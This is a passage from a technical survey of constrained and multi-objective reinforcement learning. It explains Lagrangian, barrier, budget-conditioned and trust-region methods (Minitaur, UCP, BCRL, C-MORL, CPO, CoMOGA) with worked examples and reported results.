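In the first two tasks, the agent can save most of the effort without losing reward, so its reward stays well above the required 0.9. In the walking task, moving more slowly also saves effort, so the agent slows down until its reward has fallen almost to 0.9.

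They also trained a real robot arm to move a cube to a target while keeping it visible to a camera 95 per cent of the time. For about the first 200 training steps, nearly all the weight was on visibility. Once the arm met the bound, the weight shifted until about 80 per cent of it was on reaching the target.

### From a speed to a bound on value

The simulated Minitaur walks over rough ground that it can't see and that changes in every run. It also has to cope with noisy sensors, a 20-millisecond control delay, and random pushes. At each step, its reward is its forward speed, and its cost is the motors' power plus a constant penalty if its legs hit its body.

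The critic predicts a discounted sum of future speeds, so the minimum speed ε has to be converted to the same scale. At a constant speed v the sum is v/(1 − γ), so the bound is ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a minimum speed of 0.5 m/s becomes a minimum value of 50.

For a robot in steady motion, the average value over the states it visits equals its average speed divided by 1 − γ, so a bound on average value is equivalent to a bound on average speed. This equality doesn't hold while the robot is accelerating from a standstill, and Bohez and colleagues excluded the first tenth of a second from their measurements.

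### A bounded weighted average of speed and power

Write Qr and Qc for the predicted discounted sums of speed and power, and V for the bound ε/(1 − γ). The Lagrangian for a given state and action is then λ(Qr − V) − Qc. Because the robot can't walk at first, λ may grow very large before the robot reaches the required speed. To keep the values bounded, Bohez and colleagues divide by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did a year later:

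[λ(Qr − V) − Qc] / (1 + λ).

The result is a weighted average of the speed and power terms. Bohez and colleagues learn the logarithm of λ to keep λ positive. They also cap λ so that power always keeps a small weight. Training starts at the cap, so the robot learns to walk before it learns to save power.

The dual update has to omit the division by 1 + λ. The derivative of the whole fraction with respect to λ is (Qr − V + Qc)/(1 + λ)², which is zero when the speed value falls short of its bound by exactly the power cost. Updating λ with this derivative would therefore make it settle where the bound is violated. Bohez and colleagues instead use only λ(Qr − V), whose derivative is zero when the speed value equals its bound.

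### A multiplier for every state

With a single multiplier, fast stretches can make up for slow ones. A robot that alternates between five seconds at 1 m/s and five seconds standing still averages 0.5 m/s and meets the constraint. To prevent this, Bohez and colleagues require the expected value of Qr to be at least V in every state the policy visits.

Each state s then has its own multiplier λ(s) and its own dual update, based on the predicted value in that state. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so the neural network that predicts speed and power also outputs λ(s), on the assumption that similar states need similar multipliers.

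The alternating robot now violates the constraint. At the start of a standing phase, the discounted average of its future speed is below 0.01 m/s, so λ(s) rises there.

Bohez and colleagues call this a per-step constraint, but it still allows brief slowdowns. The controller acts 100 times a second, and at γ = 0.99 about 63 per cent of the weight in the discounted average falls on the next second. If the robot switched between 1 m/s and a standstill every tenth of a second, its discounted average speed would be 0.475 m/s even at the start of a standstill, which is almost enough to satisfy the constraint.

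A fixed bound may be impossible to meet from some states. For example, a pendulum hanging straight down needs time to swing up. The method also allows the bound to depend on the state, which would avoid raising the multiplier where no policy could meet a fixed bound.

At a speed level of 0.5 m/s, a single multiplier made the robot swing widely during training between walking too slowly on little power and too fast on a lot of power before it eventually settled. With per-state multipliers, the robot stayed closer to 0.5 m/s and used slightly less power, and the multipliers were generally lower.

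The lower power must come from better training. Requiring a minimum in every state is stricter than requiring it on average, so the constraint itself can only raise the best achievable power or leave it unchanged. One likely reason for the better training is that λ(s) changes as soon as the robot enters a slower state, much as the proportional term in PID control responds to the present violation. A single multiplier changes only as training proceeds. Bohez and colleagues did not compare their method with a PID-controlled multiplier.

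### Fixed levels against constant penalties

The comparison method subtracts a constant penalty per watt from the speed reward. With plain speed as the reward, it produced no moderate speeds. The robot stood still at a penalty of 0.003, and at 0.001 or less it ran at about 1.25 m/s and reached the end of the course early. Bohez and colleagues therefore also capped the speed reward at the target, so going faster earned nothing extra.

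The next table compares their method with the capped reward at a penalty of 0.001. It shows the speed relative to the target in m/s and the power in watts, averaged over four training runs with 100 test episodes each.

| Target speed | Constrained | Constant penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.01, 127 | −0.01, 104 |
| 0.2 | +0.03, 107 | −0.01, 210 |
| 0.3 | +0.04, 90 | +0.06, 155 |
| 0.4 | +0.05, 133 | +0.06, 196 |
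| 0.5 | +0.05, 143 | +0.13, 251 |

At a target speed of 0.5 m/s, the constrained robot overshot by 0.05 m/s and used 143 W, while the robot with the constant penalty overshot by 0.13 m/s and used 251 W. Overshooting makes sense under a capped reward, because a robot that walks slightly too fast is less likely to dip below the target and lose reward.

Part of the constrained method's advantage comes from better optimisation. With the uncapped reward and a penalty of 0.003, the robot that stood still used 55 W and scored −0.003 × 55 = −0.16. The constrained policy for 0.5 m/s would have scored 0.55 − 0.003 × 143 = 0.12, so standing still was not the optimum at that weight. The learner probably got stuck because an untrained robot is penalised for every movement before it gains any speed. Starting with nearly all the weight on speed avoids this problem.

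Some of the constrained runs weren't optimal either. The policies trained for 0.1 and 0.2 m/s lie below the frontier, because the policy trained for 0.3 m/s also satisfies those levels and uses less power.

### Making the level an input

Bohez and colleagues covered all speeds in a single training run by giving the target speed to the policy, the critic and the multiplier network. They drew the targets uniformly at random between 0 and 0.5 m/s. The multiplier becomes λ(s, ε), so the penalty weight for missing the target can be larger for high targets than for low ones. After training, the user sets the target and the same network produces the policy for it.

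| Target speed | Achieved speed | Power | Power relative to a separately trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 84 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 142 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 175 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 188 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 253 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 361 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 774 | – |

The policy met every target in its training range, but at 0.5 m/s it used 361 W, compared with 143 W for a policy trained at that level alone. Bohez and colleagues explain that different gaits are best at different speeds, but the level-conditioned policy mostly changed its stride length. They suspect the network was too simple to learn several gaits.

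At 0.6 m/s, outside the training range, the robot missed the target speed by 0.04 m/s and its total penalty more than doubled, to 774 W. Some of that probably reflects collisions rather than electrical power, because the robot's longer strides made its legs collide.

A constant penalty worked even worse for the level-conditioned policy. With a penalty of 0.001, the robot met the 0.1 m/s target but was 0.07 m/s too slow at the 0.4 m/s target and 0.1 m/s too slow at the 0.5 m/s target. This is consistent with a concave frontier, where higher levels need a higher λ.

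One training run thus replaces five, or however many levels the user wants, and the operator can change the speed without switching policies. However, the single policy performs much worse at individual levels. Because the constraint sets only a minimum speed, the two separate policies trained at 0.3 and 0.5 m/s could cover every level from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, using 90 or 143 W, and would outperform the level-conditioned policy at each one. The level input is more useful if the operator wants the robot to actually walk slowly.

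The level-conditioned policy also gives a poor estimate of the frontier's shape. Its power rises by 109 W between 0.4 and 0.5 m/s, but the separately trained policies differ by only 10 W. Someone using it to choose a speed would greatly overestimate the extra power needed to go faster. In principle, the level is just another part of the state, so a large enough network with enough training would perform as well as the separate policies. The gap in performance shows how far this network and this amount of training fell short of that.

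A-CRL, from the monitoring problem, also covers a whole frontier with one network, but its input is λ. No value of λ uniquely identifies a mixture such as the one required at ε = 7 in the three-action example. A level-conditioned policy can represent that mixture as its output for the input 7, although it must still learn the mixture in training.

### Budgets that shrink during an episode

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) give the policy its remaining cost budget as an input. This input starts at a chosen budget b and falls with every cost, so the agent can take more care when little is left. During training, they draw b at random between 0 and 30. Their method, UCP, keeps a separate multiplier for each of 31 starting budgets.

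They also replace the limit on the average cost. UCP requires

E[max(0, C − b)] ≤ 0,

where C is the cost of an episode. The left side is the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget, so strictly no episode may exceed it. To estimate this amount, the critic predicts 100 quantiles of the future cost instead of its mean.

In their example, an agent can either collect 1 and continue or stop, and its total should be at most 1. If the limit applies to the average total, the best policy without memory continues with probability 1/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9, it collects nothing in 47 per cent of runs and more than 1 in 28 per cent. An agent that sees its remaining budget can collect 1 and then stop in every run.

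The excess in the new constraint is never negative, so the dual update raises the multiplier λ after each violation but cannot lower it when all episodes stay within budget. Early violations therefore leave λ permanently too high. To fix this, Moghimi and Ávila Pires subtract a small tolerance from the measured excess, so λ falls whenever the excess is below that tolerance.

They tested this in CarGoal1, where a simulated car drives to goals past hazards. At a budget of 0, the average return was 13.3 without a tolerance, 26.2 with a tolerance of 0.000001 and 28.4 with 0.0001. The average cost also rose, from 0.8 to 1.5 and then 1.8. At a budget of 25, the tolerance had little effect on the return, which stayed between 32.8 and 33.9. In a plain dual update, a tolerance of 0.000001 would lower λ extremely slowly, so the optimiser probably enlarges such small steps.

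The next table compares one UCP policy with policies trained separately for each budget. All figures are from CarGoal1.

| Budget | One policy: return, average cost | Separate policies: return, average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.2, 1.5 | 9.6, 0.7 |
| 5 | 30.1, 2.2 | 27.6, 1.1 |
| 15 | 32.2, 6.4 | 28.8, 1.5 |
| 25 | 33.3, 11.0 | 30.1, 2.9 |

Unlike in the Minitaur experiment, the single policy has a higher return than the separate policies at every budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires think that the random budgets lead to more varied training data. But the single policy also uses more of each budget, and the two fronts are close when return is plotted against achieved cost. At an average cost of 1.5, the separate policy for a budget of 15 has a return of 28.8, compared with 26.2 for the single policy. At a return of 30.1, the single policy has the lower cost, 2.2 compared with 2.9. So the single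 policy mainly reaches further along the frontier, and it does so with a quarter of the training.

The same study also tests a version of UCP with an ordinary limit on the average cost, which is closer to what Bohez and colleagues did. In that version, a single policy trained for all budgets did perform worse than separately trained ones. At a budget of 25, the single policy earned 34.0 at an average cost of 24.4, while the separate policy earned 36.8 at a cost of 21.1. In another task, CarCircle2, the single policy's average cost was 83.9, more than three times the budget, while the separate policy's was 7.9.

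Fewer episodes exceed the budget under the stricter constraint. In CarGoal1, UCP exceeded a budget of 25 in 9.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 29 per cent for a Lagrangian agent that had the same kind of critic but limited only the average cost and took no budget input. That agent earned a reward of 36.7 at an average cost of 19.2, so it is the better choice if only the average matters. PPO-Lagrangian earned just 14.8 on the same task, so most of UCP's lead over PPO-Lagrangian comes from the critic and other parts of the learner, not from the budget input or the new constraint.

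The return also depended on the number of multipliers. With four, spaced 10 units of cost apart, the return at a budget of 5 was 0.1, compared with 30.1 for 31 multipliers. A level-conditioned method may therefore have to distinguish levels quite finely during training, even if the user needs only a few.

UCP's final policy is not guaranteed to be optimal or to meet the constraint. In theory, dynamic programming can solve the problem for a fixed multiplier, but the working version departs from that theory by tracking undiscounted costs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires call the lack of theory a key limitation.

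### Budget-conditioned reachability for recorded data

A ship can't learn to avoid collisions by trial and error. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train policies from a fixed set of recorded experience and dispense with the multiplier. Their method, BCRL, also adds a budget to the state, but uses it to rule out actions:

1. Ignore the reward and learn Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that is possible after taking action a in state s.
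2. In a state with budget δ, allow only actions with Q*(s, a) ≤ δ.
3. Maximise the reward using only the allowed actions.

If nothing is random, each step subtracts its cost from the budget and divides the remainder by γ to account for discounting. This rule fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action costs 1, then leads with equal probability to a state with no further costs or to one where the lowest possible cost is 8. Ignoring discounting, Q* is 1 + (0 + 8)/2 = 5, so the method allows the action. The rule then leaves a budget of 4 in both states, and no action fits within that budget in the second state.

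BCRL instead sets the next budget to

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a))/γ,

where V*(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state. The second term carries over the slack that remained after choosing the action. In the example there is no slack, so the new budget is 0 in the good state and 8 in the bad one. The average is 4, which is exactly what remains of the original budget after paying 1.

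Brahmanage and Kumar prove that every policy that follows these rules meets the original limit on expected cost if Q* and V* are exact and the limit is achievable. Individual runs can still exceed it, as the bad state shows. In random environments, the rules may exclude some policies that would have met the limit, so the best reward can be lower than in the original constrained problem. In a small grid world, where linear programming gives the exact optimum, the loss in reward was slight and shrank as the movements became less random.

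The proof doesn't extend to the version that learns from data, which has to estimate Q* and doesn't explicitly forbid any action at run time. That version trains only on combinations of action and budget that are safe according to the estimate, and relies on the policy staying close to them.

BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, and on 16 of them it had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit. Each average combines results for three limits, so it could hide a missed limit if the policy stayed well below the other two. Tracing a frontier would require separate results for each limit. On the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the average cost was only 57 per cent of the limit, which suggests that the policies gave up reward unnecessarily.

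Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a ship's controller on about two years of traffic records from the Singapore Strait. In busy simulated traffic, its rate of close encounters (coming within 555 metres of another vessel) was 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains, and it reached its destination in 88 per cent of runs. One competing method had a lower rate of close encounters, 23 per cent, but reached the destination in only 73 per cent of runs.

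### Changing the multiplier after training

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) traces a front from one trained model without giving the network a level, a budget or a multiplier. For each joint action of two agents, the model outputs the expected future reward and the expected future constraint return. The agents choose actions by adding λ times the second output to the first, so the user can change λ after training and measure the result.

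Suppose action A has outputs of 10 and −5, and action B has 9 and −1. The agents choose A if λ is below 0.25 and B if it is above. For larger teams, a coordination graph links every pair of agents, and all pairs share the same network. The agents then exchange messages to find a joint action with a high total score.

The second output is flawed because it predicts the constraint return as if the agents will choose actions by reward alone from the next step onwards. Suppose an agent can enter a left room, which is worth 7 and has no collisions, or a right room with two paths. One path is worth 10 and has one collision, and the other is worth 9 and has none. At λ = 5, the safe path is best, with a score of 9. But the prediction is based on the other path, so the right room scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the agent goes left for 7. At λ = 2, the right room scores 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent enters it and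 then takes the safe path for 9. Raising λ from 2 to 5 therefore lowers the reward from 9 to 7 without preventing any collisions.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that both outputs converge if each agent's movements depend only on its own state and actions and the learner stores a separate value for every case. They also prove a convergence result for the multiplier, but acknowledge that, because of this mismatch, the guarantees don't strictly apply to the policy the agents carry out. Making λ an input to the network, as in A-CRL, would remove the mismatch. They describe this version but leave testing it to future work.

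They tested the method with teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents that had to spread out over target positions without touching. With three agents and λ between 0.05 and 1, the team covered 70 to 82 per cent of the targets at 93 to 99 per cent safety. The method's front dominated the results of five other methods, each of which needed a new training run for every point. With ten agents, one of those methods achieved similar coverage at some points, but with much more variation.

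Setting λ to 5 or above gave points that were dominated by those from moderate values, as in the two-room example. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues attribute this to agents dodging erratically and causing new collisions. The points near λ = 0 were also dominated, because several agents headed for the same target. Lowering λ to zero couldn't reduce coverage if the agents maximised it exactly, so these points must result from errors in learning or coordination, or from a mismatch between the training reward, which depends on distances, and the share of targets covered.

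Sweeping λ in this way is a weighted-sum method without retraining. To meet a particular level, the user has to run the team at several values of λ, measure the collisions and keep the best value that satisfies the constraint. If the required policy is a mixture, the user may also have to alternate between two values of λ.

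## C-MORL: filling gaps in a front with constrained updates

The Minitaur's level-conditioned policy saved training runs but used more power than separately trained policies. Another way to save training is to keep separate policies but start new ones from policies that already work. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with C-MORL, an algorithm that trains a few policies with fixed weights on the objectives, then fills the gaps between them with short constrained updates.

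### Two stages

The first stage is a small weight sweep. For tasks with two objectives, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained six policies with PPO, using the weights (0, 1), (0.2, 0.8) and so on up to (1, 0). They also saved intermediate policies, so the second stage had more than six policies to choose from.

The second stage repeats four steps:

1. Discard every policy that another one dominates.
2. Select the policies at the two ends of the front and those in its sparsest regions.
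3. From each selected policy, start one run per objective. Each update in a run raises that objective and keeps the other above a level close to its present value.
4. Store the policy after every update, then return to step 1.

With five selected policies, two directions and 60 updates in each direction, this makes 600 updates.

C-MORL uses crowding distance, a measure from evolutionary optimisation, to identify the sparse regions of the front. A policy's crowding distance is a sum with one term per objective. Each term is the difference between the policy's two neighbours on the front in that objective, divided by the front's range in the same objective.

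Trying more weights would not necessarily fill the gaps. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe area. The robot largely ignored the boundary when the penalty weight was 1, and when it was 5, the robot avoided the penalty but never learned to earn any reward.

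### One extension run in numbers

Suppose the best achievable returns lie on the quarter circle J1² + J2² = 100, and the first stage has produced (0, 10), (2.8, 9.6), (6, 8) and (10, 0). The crowding distance of (2.8, 9.6) is (6 − 0)/10 + (10 − 8)/10 = 0.8. For (6, 8) it is (10 − 2.8)/10 + (9.6 − 0)/10 = 1.68, so C-MORL ranks (6, 8) higher because of the large gap between it and (10, 0).

To raise J1, C-MORL sets the level at ε = β × (current J2), where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the first level is 7.2. If the solver finds the exact optimum each time, the run goes like this:

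| Update | Current J2 | Level ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 7.20 | (6.94, 7.20) |
| 2 | 7.20 | 6.48 | (7.62, 6.48) |
| 3 | 6.48 | 5.83 | (8.12, 5.83) |
| 4 | 5.83 | 5.25 | (8.51, 5.25) |

With (0, 0) as the reference point, these four policies raise the hypervolume from 52.5 to 68.6, out of a possible 78.5. The run in the other direction maximises J2 subject to J1 ≥ 5.4, and its first update gives (5.4, 8.42).

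The rule limits how far J2 can fall in each update. Because the limit is based on the current policy's J2, these drops can accumulate and let a run cross a gap in the front. J2 can fall to 35 per cent of its starting value after ten updates and to 0.2 per cent after 60. In practice, an update is only a few gradient steps, so it will often change the policy less than the constraint allows.

### What the level rule guarantees

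Liu, Xu and colleagues first derive a stricter condition, which requires ε to be at least the highest J2 value on the front below the current policy's. They state that any solution is then Pareto optimal. In practice they use β instead, because the stricter condition could exclude useful policies and requires a comparison with the whole front before every update.

By Miettinen's result in the first section, an exact solution is weakly Pareto optimal at any constraint level, whether or not this condition holds. If that solution is unique, it is fully Pareto optimal.

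The condition also does not guarantee full Pareto optimality, because solutions can tie. If the parcel robot starts from brisk, the next lower J2 on its front is 1, so ε = 2 meets the condition. But at that level, as in the first section, the solver may return brisk with headlights. The proof omits the case where the starting policy itself dominates the solution. This case does no harm in C-MORL, which still has the starting policy and discards the dominated solution.

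The β rule can be tighter or looser than the condition. In the quarter-circle example, the next J2 value below 8 is 0, so the level of 7.2 easily meets the condition. If the front already had a policy with J2 = 7.5, a level of 7.2 would violate the condition, though an exact solution would still be at least weakly Pareto optimal.

Neither result applies directly in practice, because C-MORL makes one approximate update per level. The new policy may lie below the true front, and C-MORL discards that policy only if it has found another that dominates it.

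### Negative returns and the choice of zero

The β rule works as intended only when J2 is positive. If J2 is −100 and β is 0.9, the level is 0.9 × (−100) = −90, so the policy has to improve J2 by 10 instead of being allowed to lose 10. If the policy is already on the front, this forces J1 down, even though the update is meant to raise it.

This matters for benchmarks such as MO-Humanoid-2d, in which a simulated humanoid has to move fast with little effort. The stated second reward is −10 times the sum of the squared motor commands, so J2 is negative for any policy that uses the motors. Liu, Xu and colleagues don't discuss this case. A constant bonus for each step the humanoid stays upright, which is common in such tasks, could make the returns positive.

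However, the rule then depends on the size of the bonus. In a building-heating task from the same study, each reward is a bonus of 23 minus a penalty, for example for energy costs. If the penalty averages 3, the reward is 20 and the level is 18, so the penalty may grow to 5. If the bonus were 103, the reward would be 100 and the level 90, so the penalty could grow to 13. The bonus therefore affects how far each update may move, even though it doesn't change which policy is better.

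Setting the level at the current J2 minus a fixed share of the front's J2 range would avoid both problems. In the quarter-circle example, a share of 10 per cent gives a first level of 8 − 1 = 7. Adding a constant to every return would then shift the level by the same constant and leave the update unchanged.

### A barrier in place of a multiplier

C-MORL doesn't train a multiplier. It uses an objective from Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, which for two objectives is

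J1 + (1/t) log(J2 − ε),

where t is a positive constant, set to 20 in all the C-MORL experiments. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as J2 approaches ε from above, which keeps an exact maximiser away from the boundary.

Differentiating this objective shows that the barrier has the same effect on the gradient as a multiplier of

λ = 1 / (t (J2 − ε)).

At t = 20, λ is 0.05 when J2 exceeds the level by 1, and rises to 1 when J2 exceeds it by only 0.05. Because λ depends only on the current slack, it doesn't lag behind the policy as a trained multiplier does in the Safety Gym experiments.

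In the three-action example at ε = 7, the front's slope is 1.6. The barrier objective is highest where λ equals this slope, at J2 = 7 + 1/(20 × 1.6) = 7.031. There the agent plays C with probability 0.406 and B otherwise, and J1 is 4.75, which is 0.05 below the constrained optimum. The Lagrangian at λ = 1.6 has the same value for every mixture of B and C, so maximizing it cannot single one out.

The barrier also prevents the tie between brisk and brisk with headlights, because the logarithm increases with J2. At ε = 2, brisk scores 8 + (log 3)/20 = 8.055 and brisk with headlights scores 8. Any exact maximiser is Pareto optimal, as with the small bonus for J2 in the first section.

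Liu, Ding and Liu prove that the loss in J1 is at most m/t with m constraints, which is 1/t with two objectives. At the barrier's maximum, the policy also maximises the Lagrangian for the λ given above. Its Lagrangian is

J1 + λ(J2 − ε) = J1 + 1/t.

The maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best constrained value, so J1 is at most 1/t below that value. In the three-action example, J1 is 1/t below it. But the proof assumes that a point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum, and for a neural network it may be only a local one.

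A larger t reduces the loss, but *CSPO* (2026) points out that it also makes the gradients steeper near the boundary. Liu, Ding and Liu found in their experiments that both reward and cost rose with t while convergence slowed, so they suggest finding t by binary search.

### Why the barrier needs a feasible start

The logarithm is undefined when J2 is at or below ε. A barrier couldn't train the Minitaur from scratch, because the untrained robot is slower than the required speed. C-MORL's level rule avoids this problem when J2 is positive, because it sets the level below the current J2, by 10 per cent at β = 0.9. But if J2 is −100, the rule sets the level above it, at −90, and the barrier term would be the logarithm of −10, which is undefined.

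An update that is too large can also push J2 below the level. C-MORL then calculates the next level from the new, lower J2, so training can continue, but nothing makes the policy recover the lost J2.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes two drawbacks of barrier methods: a fixed barrier shifts the optimum, and the update is undefined for policies that violate the constraint. Its method, C3PO, uses a penalty that is defined everywhere. In each update, the cost can rise by up to a share w of the remaining distance to the limit before the penalty applies. With a limit of 50, a cost of 30 and w = 0.5, the cost can rise to 40 in the first update and 45 in the next. If the cost is above 50, the penalty applies until the cost is back at the limit.

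C3PO approaches a limit the user chose, whereas C-MORL's constraint level keeps changing with the policy. C-MORL's approach suits filling a gap in the front, because every intermediate policy may be useful.

### How much β matters

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested three values of β on MO-Ant-2d, where the objectives are a four-legged robot's speeds in two perpendicular directions. Hypervolume is in thousands.

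| β | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 305 ± 26 | 424 ± 25 | 2,540 ± 2,410 |
| 0.7 | 307 ± 26 | 423 ± 24 | 2,060 ± 1,510 |
| 0.9 | 308 ± 25 | 427 ± 22 | 1,710 ± 210 |

They conclude that a β of 0.9 is best on all three measures, but the differences in hypervolume and utility are far smaller than the variation between runs. In their main comparison, the same value gave a hypervolume of 313, so repeating the experiment changed the hypervolume more than changing β did. Sparsity varied much less between runs at 0.9, which is the clearest difference between the settings.

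The barrier formula suggests one reason for the small effect. If J2 is 400, the slack at the start of an update is 40 for β = 0.9 and 200 for β = 0.5. With t = 20, the implied λ is 0.00125 and 0.00025 respectively, so J2 has almost no weight in either case. λ rises only as J2 nears the constraint level, and the next update lowers that level again.

If the formula's estimates of the barrier's weight are right, an extension run is almost the same as training for J1 alone from a good starting policy and saving the intermediate results. But the estimates may be too low, because the practical version replaces J1 with PPO's clipped objective, which uses average advantages instead of full returns. Replacing the constrained updates with unconstrained ones would settle the question, but none of the published ablations does this.

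### A trust-region solver

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam, Held and colleagues, approximates J1 and J2 at each update by linear functions of the network's parameters. It then maximises J1 subject to J2 ≥ ε and a limit on how much the action probabilities may change, called the trust region. CPO needs no barrier, and it calculates a multiplier from scratch at each update instead of training one. For a single constraint, an explicit formula gives the multiplier.

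Unlike a barrier method, CPO can continue after violating the constraint. If no step within the trust region satisfies the constraint, CPO takes a step that improves J2, regardless of the effect on J1.

CPO also has a bound on how far J2 can fall short of ε after one update:

√(2δ) γ A / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region and A is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the bound is 140, too large to be of practical use in most tasks. The results were much better than the bound suggests. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in tests with three kinds of simulated robot, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little.

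Following the limit closely isn't always an advantage. Liu, Ding and Liu trained a robot to collect apples, with a loose limit of one bomb picked up per episode. CPO and the barrier method both earned almost as much reward as their unconstrained versions, but the robot picked up about one bomb per episode with CPO and about 0.25 with the barrier method. This fits the barrier method's objective, which is larger for a higher J2 when J1 is the same.

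Liu, Xu and colleagues also describe a version of C-MORL that uses CPO, which stops a run when it can't satisfy the constraint. They chose the barrier for their experiments because CPO needs second derivatives and, with several constraints, an inner optimisation loop. With two objectives there is only one constraint, so the explicit formula replaces the inner loop.

### CoMOGA: objectives as constraints

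*Constrained Policy Optimization* and C-MORL optimize one return and constrain the other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) turns both returns into constraints. Its algorithm, CoMOGA, first estimates the most each return could rise within a small region around the current parameters. It then looks for the smallest parameter change that achieves a chosen share of each rise and satisfies any safety limits.

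For example, suppose a network has two parameters and each update must stay within a region of radius 0.1. The gradient of J1 is (1, 0) and that of J2 is (−0.6, 0.8), so either return can rise by at most 0.1. Each objective has a share of one half, so both returns must rise by 0.05. The smallest change that does this is (0.05, 0.1), which is slightly too long for the region. CoMOGA shortens it to (0.045, 0.089), and both returns rise by about 0.045.

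Now suppose J2 is measured in units that make its values ten times as large. Its gradient becomes (−6, 8), and an equally weighted sum of the gradients is (−2.5, 4), so following it would lower J1. CoMOGA still makes the same change, because the required rise in J2 is also ten times as large. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024) emphasise this advantage in an earlier version of the paper, *Scale-Invariant Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

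CoMOGA solves a quadratic program at each update and has no multiplier to train. If the policy violates a safety limit, the next update deals only with safety. In tests on simulated walking robots, changing CoMOGA to handle safety limits with trained multipliers made training unstable. Changing it to combine the objectives in a weighted sum kept the robots within the limits but lowered the hypervolume.

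CoMOGA has difficulty moving along the front because, at a smooth point on it, the two gradients point in opposite directions and no small change raises both returns. C-MORL can continue from there because it allows J2 to fall. CoMOGA instead relies on a network that takes the shares as an input and is trained on many combinations of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policies may cover only a narrow part of the front. The shares also do not specify a level for J2, so a user with a fixed requirement would have to add it as a safety limit.

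### Results with two objectives

Liu, Xu and colleagues compared C-MORL with five other methods on three simulated robots with two objectives, training each method for 1.5 million steps. MO-Hopper, a one-legged robot, has to move fast and jump high. The table shows the competitor with the highest hypervolume, again in thousands. Q-Pensieve and CAPQL each train a single network that takes the weights as input.

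| Task | C-MORL: hypervolume | Best competitor: hypervolume | C-MORL: sparsity | Same competitor: sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Hopper | 139 ± 1 | Q-Pensieve, 126 ± 1 | 33 ± 28 | 161 ± 131 |
| MO-Ant | 313 ± 20 | GPI-LS, 310 ± 25 | 1,670 ± 850 | 3,610 ± 2,130 |
| MO-Humanoid | 343 ± 6 | CAPQL, 330 ± 5 | 1,800 ± 2,700 | below 50 |

C-MORL's hypervolume is clearly higher on MO-Hopper, by 10 per cent. On MO-Ant, its lead over GPI-LS is well within the variation between runs. On MO-Humanoid, its hypervolume is 4 per cent higher, but its expected utility is almost the same as CAPQL's (478 ± 5 compared with 475 ± 4).

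The C-MORL paper's introduction reports hypervolumes up to 35 per cent larger than those of the best earlier methods. This matches C-MORL's lead over GPI-LS on a three-objective version of MO-Hopper. But MORL/D did better than GPI-LS there, and C-MORL's lead over MORL/D is 18 per cent.

C-MORL sometimes had worse sparsity than other methods, as on MO-Humanoid. On MO-Ant, CAPQL had a sparsity of 180, compared with 1,670 for C-MORL, but its hypervolume was only about a third of C-MORL's. Kim and colleagues adjust sparsity for the width of the front by dividing the gaps by that width before squaring them.

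Sparsity also depends on how many policies a method may keep. On MO-Hopper, cutting C-MORL's store from 100 policies to 20 left the hypervolume at 139 but raised the sparsity from 33 to 268.

The starting policies share a fixed training budget, so using more of them leaves less training for each. On MO-Hopper, the hypervolume was 138 ± 12, 139 ± 4 and 132 ± 3 with 3, 6 and 11 starting policies, respectively. Doubling the budget with six starting policies raised it to 145 ± 5.

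The evidence for crowding distance is weaker. On a three-objective version of MO-Ant, selecting policies by crowding distance gave a hypervolume of 41.0 ± 1.4 million, compared with 39.1 ± 3.1 million for random selection. With only three runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

### A line of levels or a grid

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that epsilon-constraint methods are impractical because the number of problems grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A full grid with k levels for each constrained return has k^(n − 1) problems for n objectives. With ten levels, that is 100 problems for three objectives and 100 million for nine. But for two objectives it is only ten, because just one return is constrained.

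The number of updates in C-MORL grows in proportion to the number of objectives if the other settings stay the same. Based on the stated settings, it made 600 updates for two objectives and 5,400 for nine. On a nine-objective heating task, it achieved a higher hypervolume than Q-Pensieve and CAPQL, while three other methods exceeded the 100-hour time limit.

However, these counts don't give the same coverage. A grid solved exactly covers the front to within the spacing of its levels, but C-MORL has no such guarantee. It kept at most 200 policies in the nine-objective task, while a grid with only two levels for each of the eight constrained returns would have 256 points.

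With two objectives, C-MORL saves computation mainly by starting each new policy from an existing one. A sweep of ten levels could do the same by starting each run from the solution at the neighbouring level, or it could choose its levels adaptively, like IPRO in *Divide and Conquer*. Liu, Xu and colleagues didn't compare C-MORL with a sweep that reuses solutions in this way, so their results don't show which approach needs less computation.

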